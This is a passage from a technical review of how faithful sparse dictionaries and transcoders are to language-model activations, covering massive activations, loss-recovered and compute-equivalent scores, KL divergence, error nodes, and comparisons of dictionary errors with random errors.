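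The first position causes much of this in GPT-2. When Delisle and Tan left the loss at that position out of the importance ranking, the share of the top 50 that recurred rose from 5.5 to 70 percent without retraining. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that the prediction at the first position is unusually sensitive to reconstruction error.

### Training without PC1

Delisle and Tan's remedy, which they call bypass, takes PC1 out of the dictionary's task:

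1. Compute PC1 from the training activations after subtracting their mean.
2. Subtract each activation's component along PC1 and train the dictionary on what remains.
3. When splicing, add the original PC1 component and the mean back to the reconstruction.

In every model with the problem, the recurring share of the top 50 rose from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. On Qwen, splicing in the standard dictionary raised the loss by 0.115 nats, and splicing in the bypass dictionary raised it by 0.065 nats, 44 percent less. The content error fell by 34 percent.

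Qwen is an outlier here, too. In the other eight models that Delisle and Tan compared, the loss increase shrank by 0.6 to 10.6 percent and the content error by 0.8 to 4.9 percent. The loss-increase figures come from one training run per model. In a separate comparison with three runs, the gain on Qwen persisted, but the average spliced loss on GPT-2 was 4.114 nats with either dictionary. PC1 accounts for 97 percent of GPT-2's variance, so a dominant PC1 doesn't guarantee that removing it improves the output.

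The difference probably comes from how much of each dictionary's capacity PC1 takes up. On tokens with massive activations, which are rare, the standard dictionaries for Qwen, GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B all used about 63 of their 64 active features on directions at least slightly aligned with PC1. On ordinary tokens, Qwen's dictionary still used about 27 features this way, while GPT-2's used about 3 and Pythia's about 1, so bypass frees far more capacity on Qwen. Bypass also stores one extra number per token, the PC1 component, but this explains little of Qwen's gain. With only 63 active features plus the PC1 component, the bypass dictionary kept 99 percent of the improvement in content error.

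Bypass helps less where PC1 is less dominant. It reduced the loss increase by 4.7 percent on Gemma-2-2B and 2.8 percent on Gemma-2-9B. At the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 accounts for only 11 percent of the variance, 96 percent of the top 50 features recurred without bypass and 92 percent with it.

Even with bypass, Qwen's dictionary leaves 22 percent of the content variance unexplained. Bypass also copies the PC1 component from the original activation, so a claim to understand the layer would still need a separate explanation of that component, which Qwen can't function without.

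### Which tokens are in the average?

Massive activations occur on few tokens, so the choice of tokens can greatly change the score. Leaving out the first position reduces PC1's share of the variance from 97 percent to 4 percent in GPT-2 and 3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share only falls from 99.9 to 99.7 percent, so the common practice of skipping the first token does not work for every model.

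Text length also matters, because the first token has more weight in the average when the text is shorter. Delisle and Tan evaluated one published Pythia-160M dictionary on texts of 128 and 2,049 tokens. It explained 97.6 percent of the variance on the short texts and 88.1 percent on the long ones. Outside PC1, the score rose slightly, from 80.6 to 82.2 percent. A reader who saw only the overall explained variance would conclude that the dictionary performs poorly on long texts.

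Similar outliers occur in image models. In DINOv2, a vision transformer, some background patches have activation vectors with very large norms, and PC1 accounts for 96 percent of the variance. Adding an extra token (a register) to hold the outliers reduced PC1's share to 4 percent. The explained variance of dictionaries trained on the patches then fell from 98.7 to 58.5 percent. Excluding PC1, it fell only from 65.7 to 57.1 percent.

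The size of this effect in published dictionaries depends mainly on preprocessing. For Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the content FVU is typically only 2 to 5 percent higher than the total FVU. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope leave out special tokens, and OpenAI scales every activation to the same length. Undoing that scaling for one GPT-2 dictionary raised the ratio of content to total FVU from 1.03 to 10.9. For Gemma Scope 2, which Delisle and Tan tested on Gemma-3-1B, the median ratio was 2.1, so the reported score understates the content error by about half.

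Qwen Scope, a set of dictionaries for Qwen models, had a median ratio of 98.8 when Delisle and Tan included all tokens. Its developers had removed extremely long activations before training, so this test includes tokens the dictionaries were not meant for. At layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, one dictionary explained 85 percent of the variance on all tokens, but its squared error outside PC1 was almost 16 times the content variance. Leaving out the longest 0.8 percent of activations lowered its explained variance to 72 percent and the ratio to 1.03. The lower score is more informative because it describes the tokens the dictionary can reconstruct.

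Removing long activations from training is a disadvantage if the dictionary later replaces every activation. Delisle and Tan trained GPT-2 dictionaries this way and then spliced them in at all positions, including those with the massive activations excluded from training. The model's loss was 5.32 nats with the filtered dictionary, compared with 4.11 with the standard one. On ordinary tokens, the filtered dictionary was slightly more accurate.

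## What does a small loss increase hide?

Splicing reveals errors that explained variance misses, but papers usually reduce the result to a single score, which can make a badly damaged model look nearly intact. Loss recovered, the most familiar of these scores, has this problem because its baseline is a model that barely works.

### The reference point

Loss recovered combines the model's losses on the same text under three conditions: intact, spliced, and with the activation set to zero.

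loss recovered = (L_zero − L_spliced) / (L_zero − L_intact)

The score is 1 if splicing in the reconstruction leaves the loss unchanged and 0 if the reconstruction does no better than a vector of zeros. Suppose the loss is 2 nats for the intact model, 3 with the reconstruction spliced in and 13 with zeros in its place. The score is then (13 − 3)/(13 − 2) = 10/11, or 91 percent. But a loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of 0.135 for the correct token, and a loss of 3 nats to 0.050, so splicing reduces that probability by almost two thirds.

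The score is high because the zero baseline is so bad. Zeroing the residual stream halfway through a model erases everything the earlier layers have computed, including which token is at each position. The resulting loss of 13 nats is worse than that of uniform guessing, which would have a loss of 10.8 nats for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and would score 20 percent. Predicting each token by its overall frequency, ignoring context, would score 55 percent if its loss were 7 nats.

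The baseline also depends on where the dictionary is inserted. Zeroing a single MLP's output raises the loss less than zeroing the residual stream, because the rest of the stream remains. If it raised the loss only from 2 to 3.5 nats, the same spliced loss of 3 would give a loss recovered of 33 percent instead of 91. A residual-stream dictionary can therefore have a higher loss recovered than an MLP dictionary while increasing the loss more.

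Anders and Bloom (2024), in *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*, put the usual range for good dictionaries at 80 to 99 percent. They called the zero baseline generous and warned that a model at 80 percent predicts only as well as a much smaller one. Reporting the intact and spliced losses separately avoids the baseline problem, but a raw increase is also hard to judge because language models improve quickly at first and slowly later. A half-nat improvement near the end of training represents far more learning than one near the start.

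### Loss as training compute

In 2024, Gao and colleagues proposed a scale that takes this into account. They asked how much pretraining compute, the total amount of calculation spent on training, a model would need to reach the same loss as the spliced model. The conversion has three steps:

1. Splice in the reconstruction and measure the loss.
2. On a curve of loss against training compute, find the point with that loss.
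3. Divide the compute at that point by the compute used to train the original model.

The largest dictionary in "Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders" had 16 million features and reconstructed GPT-4's residual stream at one layer. When its reconstructions replaced the original activations, the loss recovered was 98.2 percent, but the resulting loss only matched that of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute.

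The two figures are compatible because loss falls slowly with compute. Suppose, for illustration, that loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Cutting compute to a tenth then raises the loss by only 12 percent, from 2 to 2.24 nats. If the zero-ablated loss is 13 nats, the loss recovered is 97.8 percent. The spliced loss of 3 nats in the earlier example, where the loss recovered was 91 percent, would correspond to about 0.03 percent of the compute.

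GPT-4 is now an old model, but few later papers report the same measure. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) reports a similar one for Pythia-160M, a small model whose developers published copies saved during training. Replacing one MLP with a learned dictionary raised the loss to that of a copy trained on 25 percent of the data. Inserting a single SAE into the residual stream raised it to that of a copy trained on about 10 percent.

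Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) give enough figures in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* to compare the two scales on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split the model's weights, rather than its activations, into small parts and ran the model with different selections of those parts switched on. Although their method isn't a sparse dictionary, the comparison still applies because the relation between loss and compute depends on the model, not on what damaged it.

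| Loss (nats) | Increase | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 2.71 (original) | 0 | 100% |
| 2.72 | 0.01 | 82.4% |
| 2.84 | 0.13 | 26.9% |
| 2.94 | 0.23 | 11.8% |
| 3.02 | 0.31 | 8.0% |

An increase of 0.13 nats, which looks small beside a loss of 2.71, gives up almost three quarters of the training.

Expressing a loss increase as lost training compute can also mislead. The loss curve is nearly flat towards the end of a long training run, so a tiny increase in loss can be equivalent to losing most of the compute. The same increase will look worse in a model that its developers trained for longer than was efficient. Bushnaq and colleagues compare their figure of 8 to 27 percent for a whole model with the 10 percent for one layer of GPT-4, but note that this assumes the developers of both models used compute about equally well. A spliced model and an early checkpoint with the same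 loss may also fail on different things.

How much a poor compute score matters depends on what the dictionary is used for. Someone who uses a few features to monitor or steer a model never has to run the model on reconstructions, and may not care that the spliced version predicts badly. But a poor score is a serious problem for a claim that the dictionary accounts for what the layer does, because most of what the model gained from training depends on something the dictionary left out.

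### What cross-entropy leaves out

Because cross-entropy loss uses only the probability of the token that came next, the rest of the distribution can change completely without affecting it. Take the sentence "The doctor picked up the", and suppose only four tokens can follow:

| Next token | P (original) | Q (spliced) | ln(P/Q) | P × ln(P/Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
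| chart | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.792 | 0.538 |
| pen | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| piano | 0.05 | 0.30 | −1.792 | −0.090 |

If the text continues with "phone", the loss increase is zero. The KL divergence is still 0.448 nats, because the original model gives "chart" six times the probability of "piano" and the spliced model swaps these two probabilities.

Testing on more text doesn't necessarily solve this. Suppose "chart" and "piano" follow such sentences equally often. Then the loss increase of 1.792 nats on "chart" cancels the decrease of 1.792 nats on "piano", and the average change stays at zero however long the test runs. The original model assigns too high a probability to "chart", and the spliced model does the same for "piano" by the same factor. The two models therefore predict equally well, but the dictionary fails to explain why the original model gives "chart" the higher probability.

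The change in loss and the KL divergence between the original and spliced models are different measures, but they are easy to confuse. In the comments under Anders and Bloom's post, a reader and one of the authors concluded that they are the same. They assigned a probability of 1 to the token that came next, which makes cross-entropy equal to the KL divergence between the text and a model, not between the two models.

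KL divergence fixes this flaw but not the problem of scale. A strong model could probably lose many of its specialised abilities and still predict common words well, so 0.1 nats of KL divergence may mean much more lost structure in such a model than in GPT-2.

### Abilities that disappear in the average

Both measures are averages over tokens, and most tokens are easy to predict. Suppose some ability matters for one token in a thousand, and the spliced model loses it entirely, which raises the loss on each of those tokens by 5 nats. The average loss rises by only 0.005 nats, which few researchers would notice. To find such failures, they have to test the spliced model on tasks that depend on the ability.

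Anders and Bloom did this in 2024 with GPT-2 small, splicing in one residual-stream dictionary at a time. Their first benchmark was LAMBADA, where the model has to predict a particular word from a passage of narrative. Without a dictionary, GPT-2 small answered 26.6 percent of 1,000 questions correctly. Dictionaries in early layers hardly changed this accuracy, while those in late layers lowered it noticeably. The dictionaries at layers 10 and 11 gave about the same average loss on these questions, but accuracy was lower with the layer 11 dictionary.

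The activation error did not help predict which questions the spliced model would get wrong. Its distribution was roughly the same whether both models, only one, or neither answered correctly. Accuracy also misses some changes in the model's output. On some questions, the right answer lost probability but still ranked first because the other answers lost more.

The second benchmark, the Children's Book Test, gives the model twenty sentences of a story and then a sentence with a missing noun. GPT-2 small scored 41.9 percent without a dictionary. Accuracy fell to about zero with a dictionary in an early layer, and to about two thirds of its original value with one in a later layer. The likely cause is that these passages are longer than the 128-token texts used to train the dictionaries. On ordinary web text, too, both the activation error and the loss increase grew sharply beyond the training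 length, most of all in early layers, so an average over short texts would not reveal the problem.

The collapse on the Children's Book Test is therefore stronger evidence about those particular dictionaries than about dictionaries in general, and training on longer texts might prevent it. LAMBADA is better evidence that a model can lose ability with little increase in average loss, though the effect there is smaller.

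### Replacing many layers at once

All the scores so far come from replacing one layer and leaving the others intact, and even these vary a great deal by layer. In Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues found that residual-stream dictionaries preserved most of the model's performance in the first two layers, much less in the next few, and gradually more after that. No set of one-layer scores can establish a claim about a whole model, because that claim has to hold when dictionaries replace every layer in the same run.

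Errors compound across layers in two ways. First, each layer adds its own error, and these errors can reinforce each other, as errors at several tokens can. Second, a dictionary late in the model receives activations that earlier reconstructions have changed, which are unlike anything in its training data. Anders and Bloom measured this second effect by replacing one layer of GPT-2 and then reconstructing the later layers' altered activations. The later dictionaries generally had larger errors and were less sparse than on normal activations. The dictionary at layer 9 did badly whichever earlier layer they replaced.

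Most work on joint replacement uses a different kind of dictionary, the transcoder. Where an SAE reproduces the activation it takes in, a transcoder takes in the input to an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, again as a sum of a few learned directions. It replaces only what the MLP adds to the residual stream, so everything else in the stream passes through untouched. In a cross-layer transcoder, the features at one layer also help predict the MLP outputs of all later layers. The predicted output at layer ℓ is

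ŷ_ℓ = W_(1→ℓ) a₁ + W_(2→ℓ) a₂ + … + W_(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ

where a₁ holds the strengths of the features at layer 1, and W_(1→ℓ) holds the directions they contribute at layer ℓ.

Bushnaq and colleagues trained one transcoder for each layer of their four-layer model, each to preserve the model's output while the other layers stayed intact. Inserting a single transcoder raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 nats, and inserting all four raised it by 0.56 to 0.99 nats. Four times the single-transcoder increase would be 0.52 to 0.76 nats, so at the upper end the joint increase was larger than the sum of the single ones. A loss increase of 0.31 nats already corresponds to training this model with 8 percent of its compute, so inserting all four transcoders corresponds to less than 8 percent.

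Training the transcoders together gives lower losses, but the result then depends on which inputs they receive during the test. Each transcoder can receive either the original model's activations or the earlier transcoders' outputs, which it must use if the replacement is to run on its own. Transcoders trained on original activations raised the loss by as little as 0.18 nats when tested on those activations, but by roughly 2.9 to 3.5 nats when tested on one another's outputs. Those trained on one another's outputs raised it by as little as 0.32 nats when tested on such outputs, and by 1.6 to 2.2 nats when tested on original activations.

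Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the jointly trained transcoders learn to compensate for each other's errors instead of imitating their own MLPs. If so, we can learn little about any one transcoder from a low loss for the whole set. The researchers' own weight-based method stayed between about 0.32 and 0.42 nats under all the protocols, worse than the best matched transcoders but far more stable.

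### How well do full replacement models work?

In the best-known attempt, *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer language model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They then built a replacement model that uses the transcoder's predictions in place of every MLP output and computes attention as usual. Their largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error, averaged over layers, was about 11.5 percent.

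The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of the test prompts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still gives this figure as the result of replacing the activations completely, describing it as about half of prompts from the Pile, a public collection of text. However, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly and with less than 80 percent confidence, to leave out trivial cases. Agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. But a match requires only the same first choice, even if the other probabilities differ, so the 50 percent figure could overstate or understate how much of the model's behaviour survives.

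Later work on image models reports milder damage, though on different measures. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) tested cross-layer transcoders in CLIP models, which match images with text. The transcoders were trained on the original activations, but in the test their errors could propagate. Replacing only the last two layers' MLPs hardly changed classification accuracy. Replacing every layer's MLP lowered it from 61.65 to 51.12 percent in one test on the CIFAR-100 image set, and from 84.34 to 70.78 percent in one on ImageNet-100.

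Those figures are for replacements that include the positions representing image patches. When the replacement covered only the class token, an extra position whose final vector the model uses to classify the image, accuracy stayed about the same even with all layers replaced. Testing only that position would have suggested almost no loss in accuracy, because the original MLPs were still processing the image patches.

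*DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs of the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell] with transcoders. Small errors can accumulate over the model's layers and over its four denoising steps. The resulting images kept the composition, object placement and style, and differed mainly in textures, small objects and sharp edges. The paper treats this as sufficient for studying the model's circuits. That is reasonable for circuits that control composition, but less so for circuits that draw fine detail, which the transcoders reproduce worst.

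Joint replacement can also reverse the ranking that activation error gives. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tried a replacement model that has no learned dictionary and keeps only the most active neurons in each MLP. On Gemma 3 4B, it initially had a high KL divergence and an FVU above 1. They then trained a linear map to correct each pruned output. This brought the KL divergence below that of transcoders, but the FVU remained substantially higher than theirs. Adding more terms to the correction lowered the FVU but not the KL divergence.

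Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that some of what transcoders reconstruct does not affect the model's behaviour. Part of the map's advantage may come from being trained on KL divergence as well as FVU. Still, the pattern recurred on other models.

### Error nodes

A replacement model that agrees with the original on half of the selected tokens is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore study each prompt with a local replacement model, built as follows:

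1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its normalisation factors and every MLP output.
2. Compute the transcoder's prediction for each MLP output and subtract it from the true output.
3. Run the replacement model with the recorded attention and normalisation held fixed, and add the differences back at every layer and token.

The local replacement model's activations and predictions match the original model's exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence that the dictionary is good. A transcoder with no features would match just as well, because the added differences would then contain the MLPs' entire outputs.

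The differences appear as error nodes in the attribution graph, a diagram of how the active features influence one another and the prediction. An error node has arrows going out but none coming in. The graph shows how it affects later features, but not what produced it or what it represents. It is therefore useful to measure how much of the graph's influence passes through features. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back through features to the input tokens rather than to an error node. The completeness score also gives partial credit when features supply most of the input to an important node.

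On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Ordinary per-layer transcoders had nearly the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. With many steps between input and output, a modest error at each step leaves few paths free of errors. Shabalin and Piotrowski classify the replacement score as a measure of reconstruction, not of how well the replacement model predicts. This makes sense because the local model has its errors corrected at every layer, so it never runs on its own reconstructions.

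On some prompts, there are so many error nodes that researchers can't trace part of the model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the features involved in the refusal. The transcoder probably reconstructed the request badly because it was unlike ordinary text. Safety researchers often want to explain how models respond to prompts like this.

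An exact match on one prompt also doesn't mean that the local model would respond to a change as the original does. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the activations in both models, the effects one layer later were similar in direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but had a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew over further layers. The local model was worst at matching the size of the effects, and larger dictionaries matched it less well than smaller ones, even though they had lower reconstruction error.

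## Are dictionary errors worse than random errors of the same size?

An error node represents whatever a dictionary missed. Researchers could leave these errors unexplained without losing much if they were mostly noise, and comparing them with random errors of the same length helps test that. In GPT-2 small, dictionary errors change the output two to four times as much as random errors spread evenly over all directions. But random errors that vary the way real activations do can change it about as much as dictionary errors do, at least in some layers.

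### Gurnee's comparison

Wes Gurnee made the comparison in March 2024, in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*. He took public dictionaries for GPT-2 small's residual stream, with 32 times as many features as the stream has dimensions, and ran them on about two million tokens in sequences of 128. He worked on one layer at a time:

1. Replace the activation x at every position with its reconstruction x̂, and measure the KL divergence from the original output.
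2. Go back to the original activations, and add to each one a random vector as long as the error x̂ − x at that position.
3. Measure the KL divergence again.

The two replacements have exactly the same squared error. Yet the KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high with the reconstructions as with the random errors, depending on the layer, and the rise in loss was two to four times as large. The whole distribution of KL divergences was higher, so a few extreme tokens can't explain the difference in the averages.

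One possible cause was that these reconstructions are shorter than the original activations. Gurnee tested this by shortening each original activation to the length of its reconstruction while keeping its direction. The KL divergence was almost zero, as one would expect if layer normalisation cancels most changes of scale. Stretching the reconstructions to the original activations' length slightly raised their KL divergence.

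Another possible cause was compounding, since errors that point the same way at many tokens reinforce each other, while independent random errors mostly don't. Gurnee tested this by changing the activation only at token 32 in 16,000 texts and tracking the KL divergence over the next 16 tokens. Every replacement had a smaller effect, but the reconstruction still produced more than twice the KL divergence of the random vector at token 32. The same was true at token 33 in every layer except layer 11. Compounding may add to the gap, but it isn't the main cause.

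The results vary widely between tokens. For individual tokens at position 48, Gurnee drew 500 random errors at layer 6, each the same length as the reconstruction error, and compared their KL divergences with that of the reconstruction. Many reconstructions were close to the random average, but many others were far worse. The 20 tokens with the largest average gaps between reconstruction and random error looked rare, but token frequency had almost no correlation with the gap. Gurnee attributed the apparent pattern to small samples, which give rare tokens extreme averages in both directions. The best predictor he found was the gap at other layers, so some tokens are hard to reconstruct faithfully throughout the model.

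Dictionaries for the attention outputs did better. Their errors caused 0.9 to 1.7 times the KL divergence of random errors, and more of the difference came from length. Gurnee had expected a smaller gap because replacing one block's output changes much less than replacing the whole residual stream. That would explain a smaller KL divergence but not a lower ratio, because the random errors are smaller too. A reader tried a similar test on the first two layers, matching cosine similarity instead of distance, and got a different result for GPT-2's first attention output, where random changes had a very large effect.

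### What the sensitivity matrix predicts

Gurnee's first suggestion was that random errors spread evenly across all directions might be a bad baseline. He imagined activations that have 1,000 dimensions but vary in only 500, in a model where the other 500 have little effect on the output. Much of a random error's length would then lie in those other dimensions.

The sensitivity matrix F makes this argument exact for small errors. The KL divergence from one error e is about ½ eᵀFe, which is the same number as half the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of F times the matrix eeᵀ. Averaging over random errors at a given token leaves F alone and replaces eeᵀ with its mean C, which is the error's covariance if the error averages to zero:

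mean KL ≈ ½ tr(F C)

Along the directions that F supplies, with sensitivities λₖ, this is

mean KL ≈ ½ Σ λₖ cₖ

where cₖ is the mean squared error along direction k. The cₖ add up to the total squared error ε². An evenly random error puts the same share, ε²/n, in each of the n directions, so its mean KL divergence is

½ ε² × (tr F / n)

The bracket is the plain average of the sensitivities. For any other kind of error, the bracket becomes a weighted average, with the most weight on the directions where the error is largest. The ratio Gurnee measured should therefore be about the weighted average divided by the plain average.

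In his example, the model is equally sensitive to 500 directions and insensitive to the other 500. A dictionary error confined to the first 500 has twice the KL divergence of a random error of the same length spread evenly over all 1,000. A ratio of 4.5 would require the model to be insensitive to about 78 percent of directions. Either ratio can arise without a flaw in the dictionary, as long as its errors lie where activations vary and the model is more sensitive there than elsewhere.

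Real sensitivities are much more uneven than this. In the GPT-2 measurements above, an error in the most sensitive direction typically caused more than 20 times the KL divergence of an average random error. Ratios of 2.2 to 4.5 therefore suggest that dictionary errors lie more in sensitive directions than random errors do, but are still far from the worst case.

The trace formula explains why there should be a gap, but it doesn't reliably predict the gap's exact size, because dictionary errors are often too large for the quadratic approximation. A direct test would compute both F and the error covariance for the same dictionary, but Gurnee's experiment computed neither.

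### A baseline made from activations

In October 2024, Lee and Heimersheim repeated Gurnee's comparison with random errors that vary more like activations. They built two kinds:

- A real mixture is the difference x₁ − x₂ between two activations from unrelated texts.
- A covariance-matched mixture is the same difference between two artificial activations, which they drew from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real ones.

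They then scaled each difference to the length of the dictionary's error. The difference between two independent activations has twice the covariance of a single one. Apart from the effect of scaling, a mixture therefore has the same C as an error spread over the directions in the same proportions as the activations.

The choice of x₁ − x₂ rather than x₁ − x, where x is the activation under test, mattered. Moving from x towards another activation also removes part of x, which a dictionary error does not necessarily do. At layer 6, directions that included −x raised the KL divergence more than mixtures did. Heimersheim and Mendel had earlier found that GPT-2 reacts more to a move towards a real activation than to a move in a random direction. In a later note in their interim research report, they express less confidence in this finding because the −x component may explain much of the difference.

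Lee and Heimersheim confirmed the gap that Gurnee had found with evenly random errors. Both kinds of mixture generally gave an average KL divergence closer to that of the reconstructions than evenly random errors did. At layer 6, the covariance-matched mixture and the reconstructions had nearly the same average, for dictionaries with a range of L0 values. The match varied considerably in other layers. Lee and Heimersheim did not determine why, but suggested that the cause might be the baseline, the dictionaries, or something particular to certain layers.

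Massive activations could distort the covariance-matched baseline. If its covariance includes the first position, one direction could account for most of the variance, and nearly all the artificial differences would lie along it. Real mixtures are less affected because few random pairs include a first-position activation. The two mixtures gave almost the same KL divergence at layer 6, so the problem probably isn't serious there, but it could be in other layers.

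The match at layer 6 was not guaranteed. Training on squared error captures the directions with the most variance first, so the remaining error should be spread more evenly across directions than the activations are. In an extreme example, one of Delisle and Tan's dictionaries explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but left 33 percent of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. The trace formula shows that ordinary errors can be as harmful as Gurnee found, but only the experiment could show that GPT-2's dictionary errors were about as harmful as mixtures.

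So if a dictionary's errors do much more damage than evenly random noise of the same length, that isn't evidence that the errors are unusual. Where the mixtures do as much damage as the dictionary, its errors are about as harmful as an arbitrary change of the same length in what the activation represents. Matching a mixture is still a low standard, because a dictionary could do less damage by putting its errors where the model is least sensitive. Dictionaries trained on the output do leave errors that have little effect for their length.

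Gurnee's result still shows that a researcher who judges an MSE by adding evenly random noise of that size to the activations will underestimate the effect of the dictionary's error, by a factor of two to four in GPT-2's residual stream. The new baseline also doesn't explain why the effect was so much worse on some tokens than on others, since Lee and Heimersheim mostly compared averages.

### One large mistake or many small ones?

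A comment under Gurnee's post suggested that the gap could be a sign of a good dictionary. Suppose later layers read an activation by taking its dot product with many feature directions, and treat small values as noise. A random error is nearly perpendicular to all of these directions, so it would change each dot product only slightly, and the network would filter out the changes. An error along a few true feature directions would change those dot products a lot. A dictionary with the right directions but slightly wrong strengths would therefore have a high KL divergence for the size of its error.

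Gurnee thought the argument made sense but doubted that it was a complete explanation. The argument predicts that reconstructions will always be among the most harmful errors of their length, but in his test with 500 random draws, many were close to the average.

We can't answer this with the trace formula, because it depends only on the covariance of the errors. Suppose one kind of error is a single large mistake on a randomly chosen feature, and another is a hundred small mistakes at once. If both have the same covariance, the formula gives them the same average KL divergence, but under the comment's hypothesis, the single large mistake should be worse.

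Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested a version of this prediction on six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, including Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B. They built candidate feature directions from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then rotated activations at layer 2 towards one candidate, towards another, and towards mixtures of the two, and recorded how far they could go before the second-to-last layer changed by a set amount. The combined effect of a change v should depend on

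Σ wᵢ |fᵢ · v|ᵖ

where the fᵢ are the candidate directions and the wᵢ their sensitivities. With p = 2 this is a quadratic form, like eᵀFe, and an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has the same effect as either one alone. With p above 2, the mixture has less effect.

For the candidates from prompt pairs, p was about 2.3 across the models. The directions of a Gemma Scope dictionary, tested only on Gemma-2-9B, also had p above 2, but by a smaller margin. Random directions and principal components had p close to 2. The pattern also held with KL divergence in place of distance at a late layer.

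An exponent of 2.3 differs only slightly from the quadratic formula when two directions are involved. An even mixture of the two has to be about 5 percent longer than a change along one direction to have the same effect. If the same rule held for a hundred equally sensitive directions at once, the mixture would have to be about 35 percent longer. This extrapolates from pairs, but it suggests that concentrating an error on a few features can make it noticeably worse, though not enough to explain a fourfold gap.

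Lee and Heimersheim's result for GPT-2 supports the same conclusion. If activations are sparse sums of features, a real mixture involves far fewer features than a covariance-matched one. Yet the two had almost the same effect at layer 6. However, they note that a real mixture also subtracts features, and a negative amount of a feature may be meaningless in the model.

Gurnee's ratios and Lee and Heimersheim's reply both come from GPT-2 small, and Gurnee suspected that other models would behave differently. These figures are a poor estimate of the gap between dictionary and random errors in a current model. There is much better evidence that unequal sensitivity persists in larger models. In Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's experiment, the response, measured by KL divergence, differed by a factor of up to about 70 between the most and least sensitive directions. They did not splice in reconstructions,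 though, so their experiment doesn't show how dictionary errors compare with random ones in those models.

### What do the errors contain?

If a dictionary lacks some of the features that a model uses, its errors will consist partly of those features, which would explain why the errors act like pieces of real activations. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for such missing features in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

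Their method relies on a difference between two kinds of mistake. Suppose a dictionary has no feature for some direction, and that direction is perpendicular to everything it does have. The missing piece is then the projection of x onto that direction, which is a linear function of x. A mistake in the strength of a feature that the dictionary does have is different, because the encoder decides which features are active by a threshold or a ranking, and no linear function of x can reproduce that. So they split the error as follows:

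1. Collect activations x and their errors x − x̂.
2. Fit the matrix B that best predicts the error from the activation, x − x̂ ≈ Bx.
3. Call Bx the linear error and whatever remains the nonlinear error.

They fitted B on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000, leaving out the first 200 tokens of each text because dictionaries reconstruct early tokens more easily. B's predictions explained 15 to 72 percent of the error vector's variance, and typically about half. If a dictionary leaves 30 percent of the activations' variance unexplained and B predicts half of that error, the linear and nonlinear parts of the error each account for about 15 percent of the activations' variance.

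Shrinkage alone does not seem to explain this result. The Gemma reconstructions were about 10 percent too short, and a reconstruction that is uniformly too short has an error proportional to x. But if that were the only cause, the predicted error would point in almost the same direction as x, with a cosine similarity close to 1, and the measured similarity was about 0.5.

The size of the error was even easier to predict than its direction. A linear function of the activation explained 70 to 95 percent of the variation in the error's squared length across tokens, with the highest values in the middle layers. After the first few layers, it was a much better predictor than the token's identity, the activation's length or the model's loss. Engels and colleagues attribute this to missing features as well. If the error is a sum of nearly perpendicular features, each feature that is present adds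 a roughly fixed amount to the error's squared length, and a linear function can add up those amounts.

Larger dictionaries also fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues predicted a larger dictionary's squared error on each token well by multiplying a smaller dictionary's error by a single constant. The prediction was somewhat worse when the dictionaries differed more in size, but still good. Gurnee had found that the same tokens were difficult at different layers of GPT-2, though he measured excess KL divergence rather than squared error. In both cases the difficulty seems to come more from the token and its context than from accidents of training.

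### Does a larger dictionary remove both parts?

In the middle layers of the Gemma models, increasing the number of features more than tenfold at a fixed L0 reduced the linear error but left the nonlinear error about constant. This fits the idea that the linear error contains features that a larger dictionary can learn. If the trend continues, adding features can't reduce the total error below a certain floor. In the other layers that Engels and colleagues examined, the nonlinear error did fall somewhat, although they had fewer dictionaries to compare.

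O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, approached the same question by narrowing the text instead of widening the dictionary. They trained dictionaries on layer 20 of the Gemma 2 models using about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These dictionaries explained roughly 15 to 20 percent more variance than general-purpose Gemma Scope dictionaries at the same L0. Their error was smaller, and a larger part of it was nonlinear. One would expect this if the medical dictionaries used features for medical directions that a general dictionary has no room for. The comparison favours the medical dictionaries, because the general ones have to cover every kind of text. It also reuses one of the models in which Engels and colleagues first found the split.

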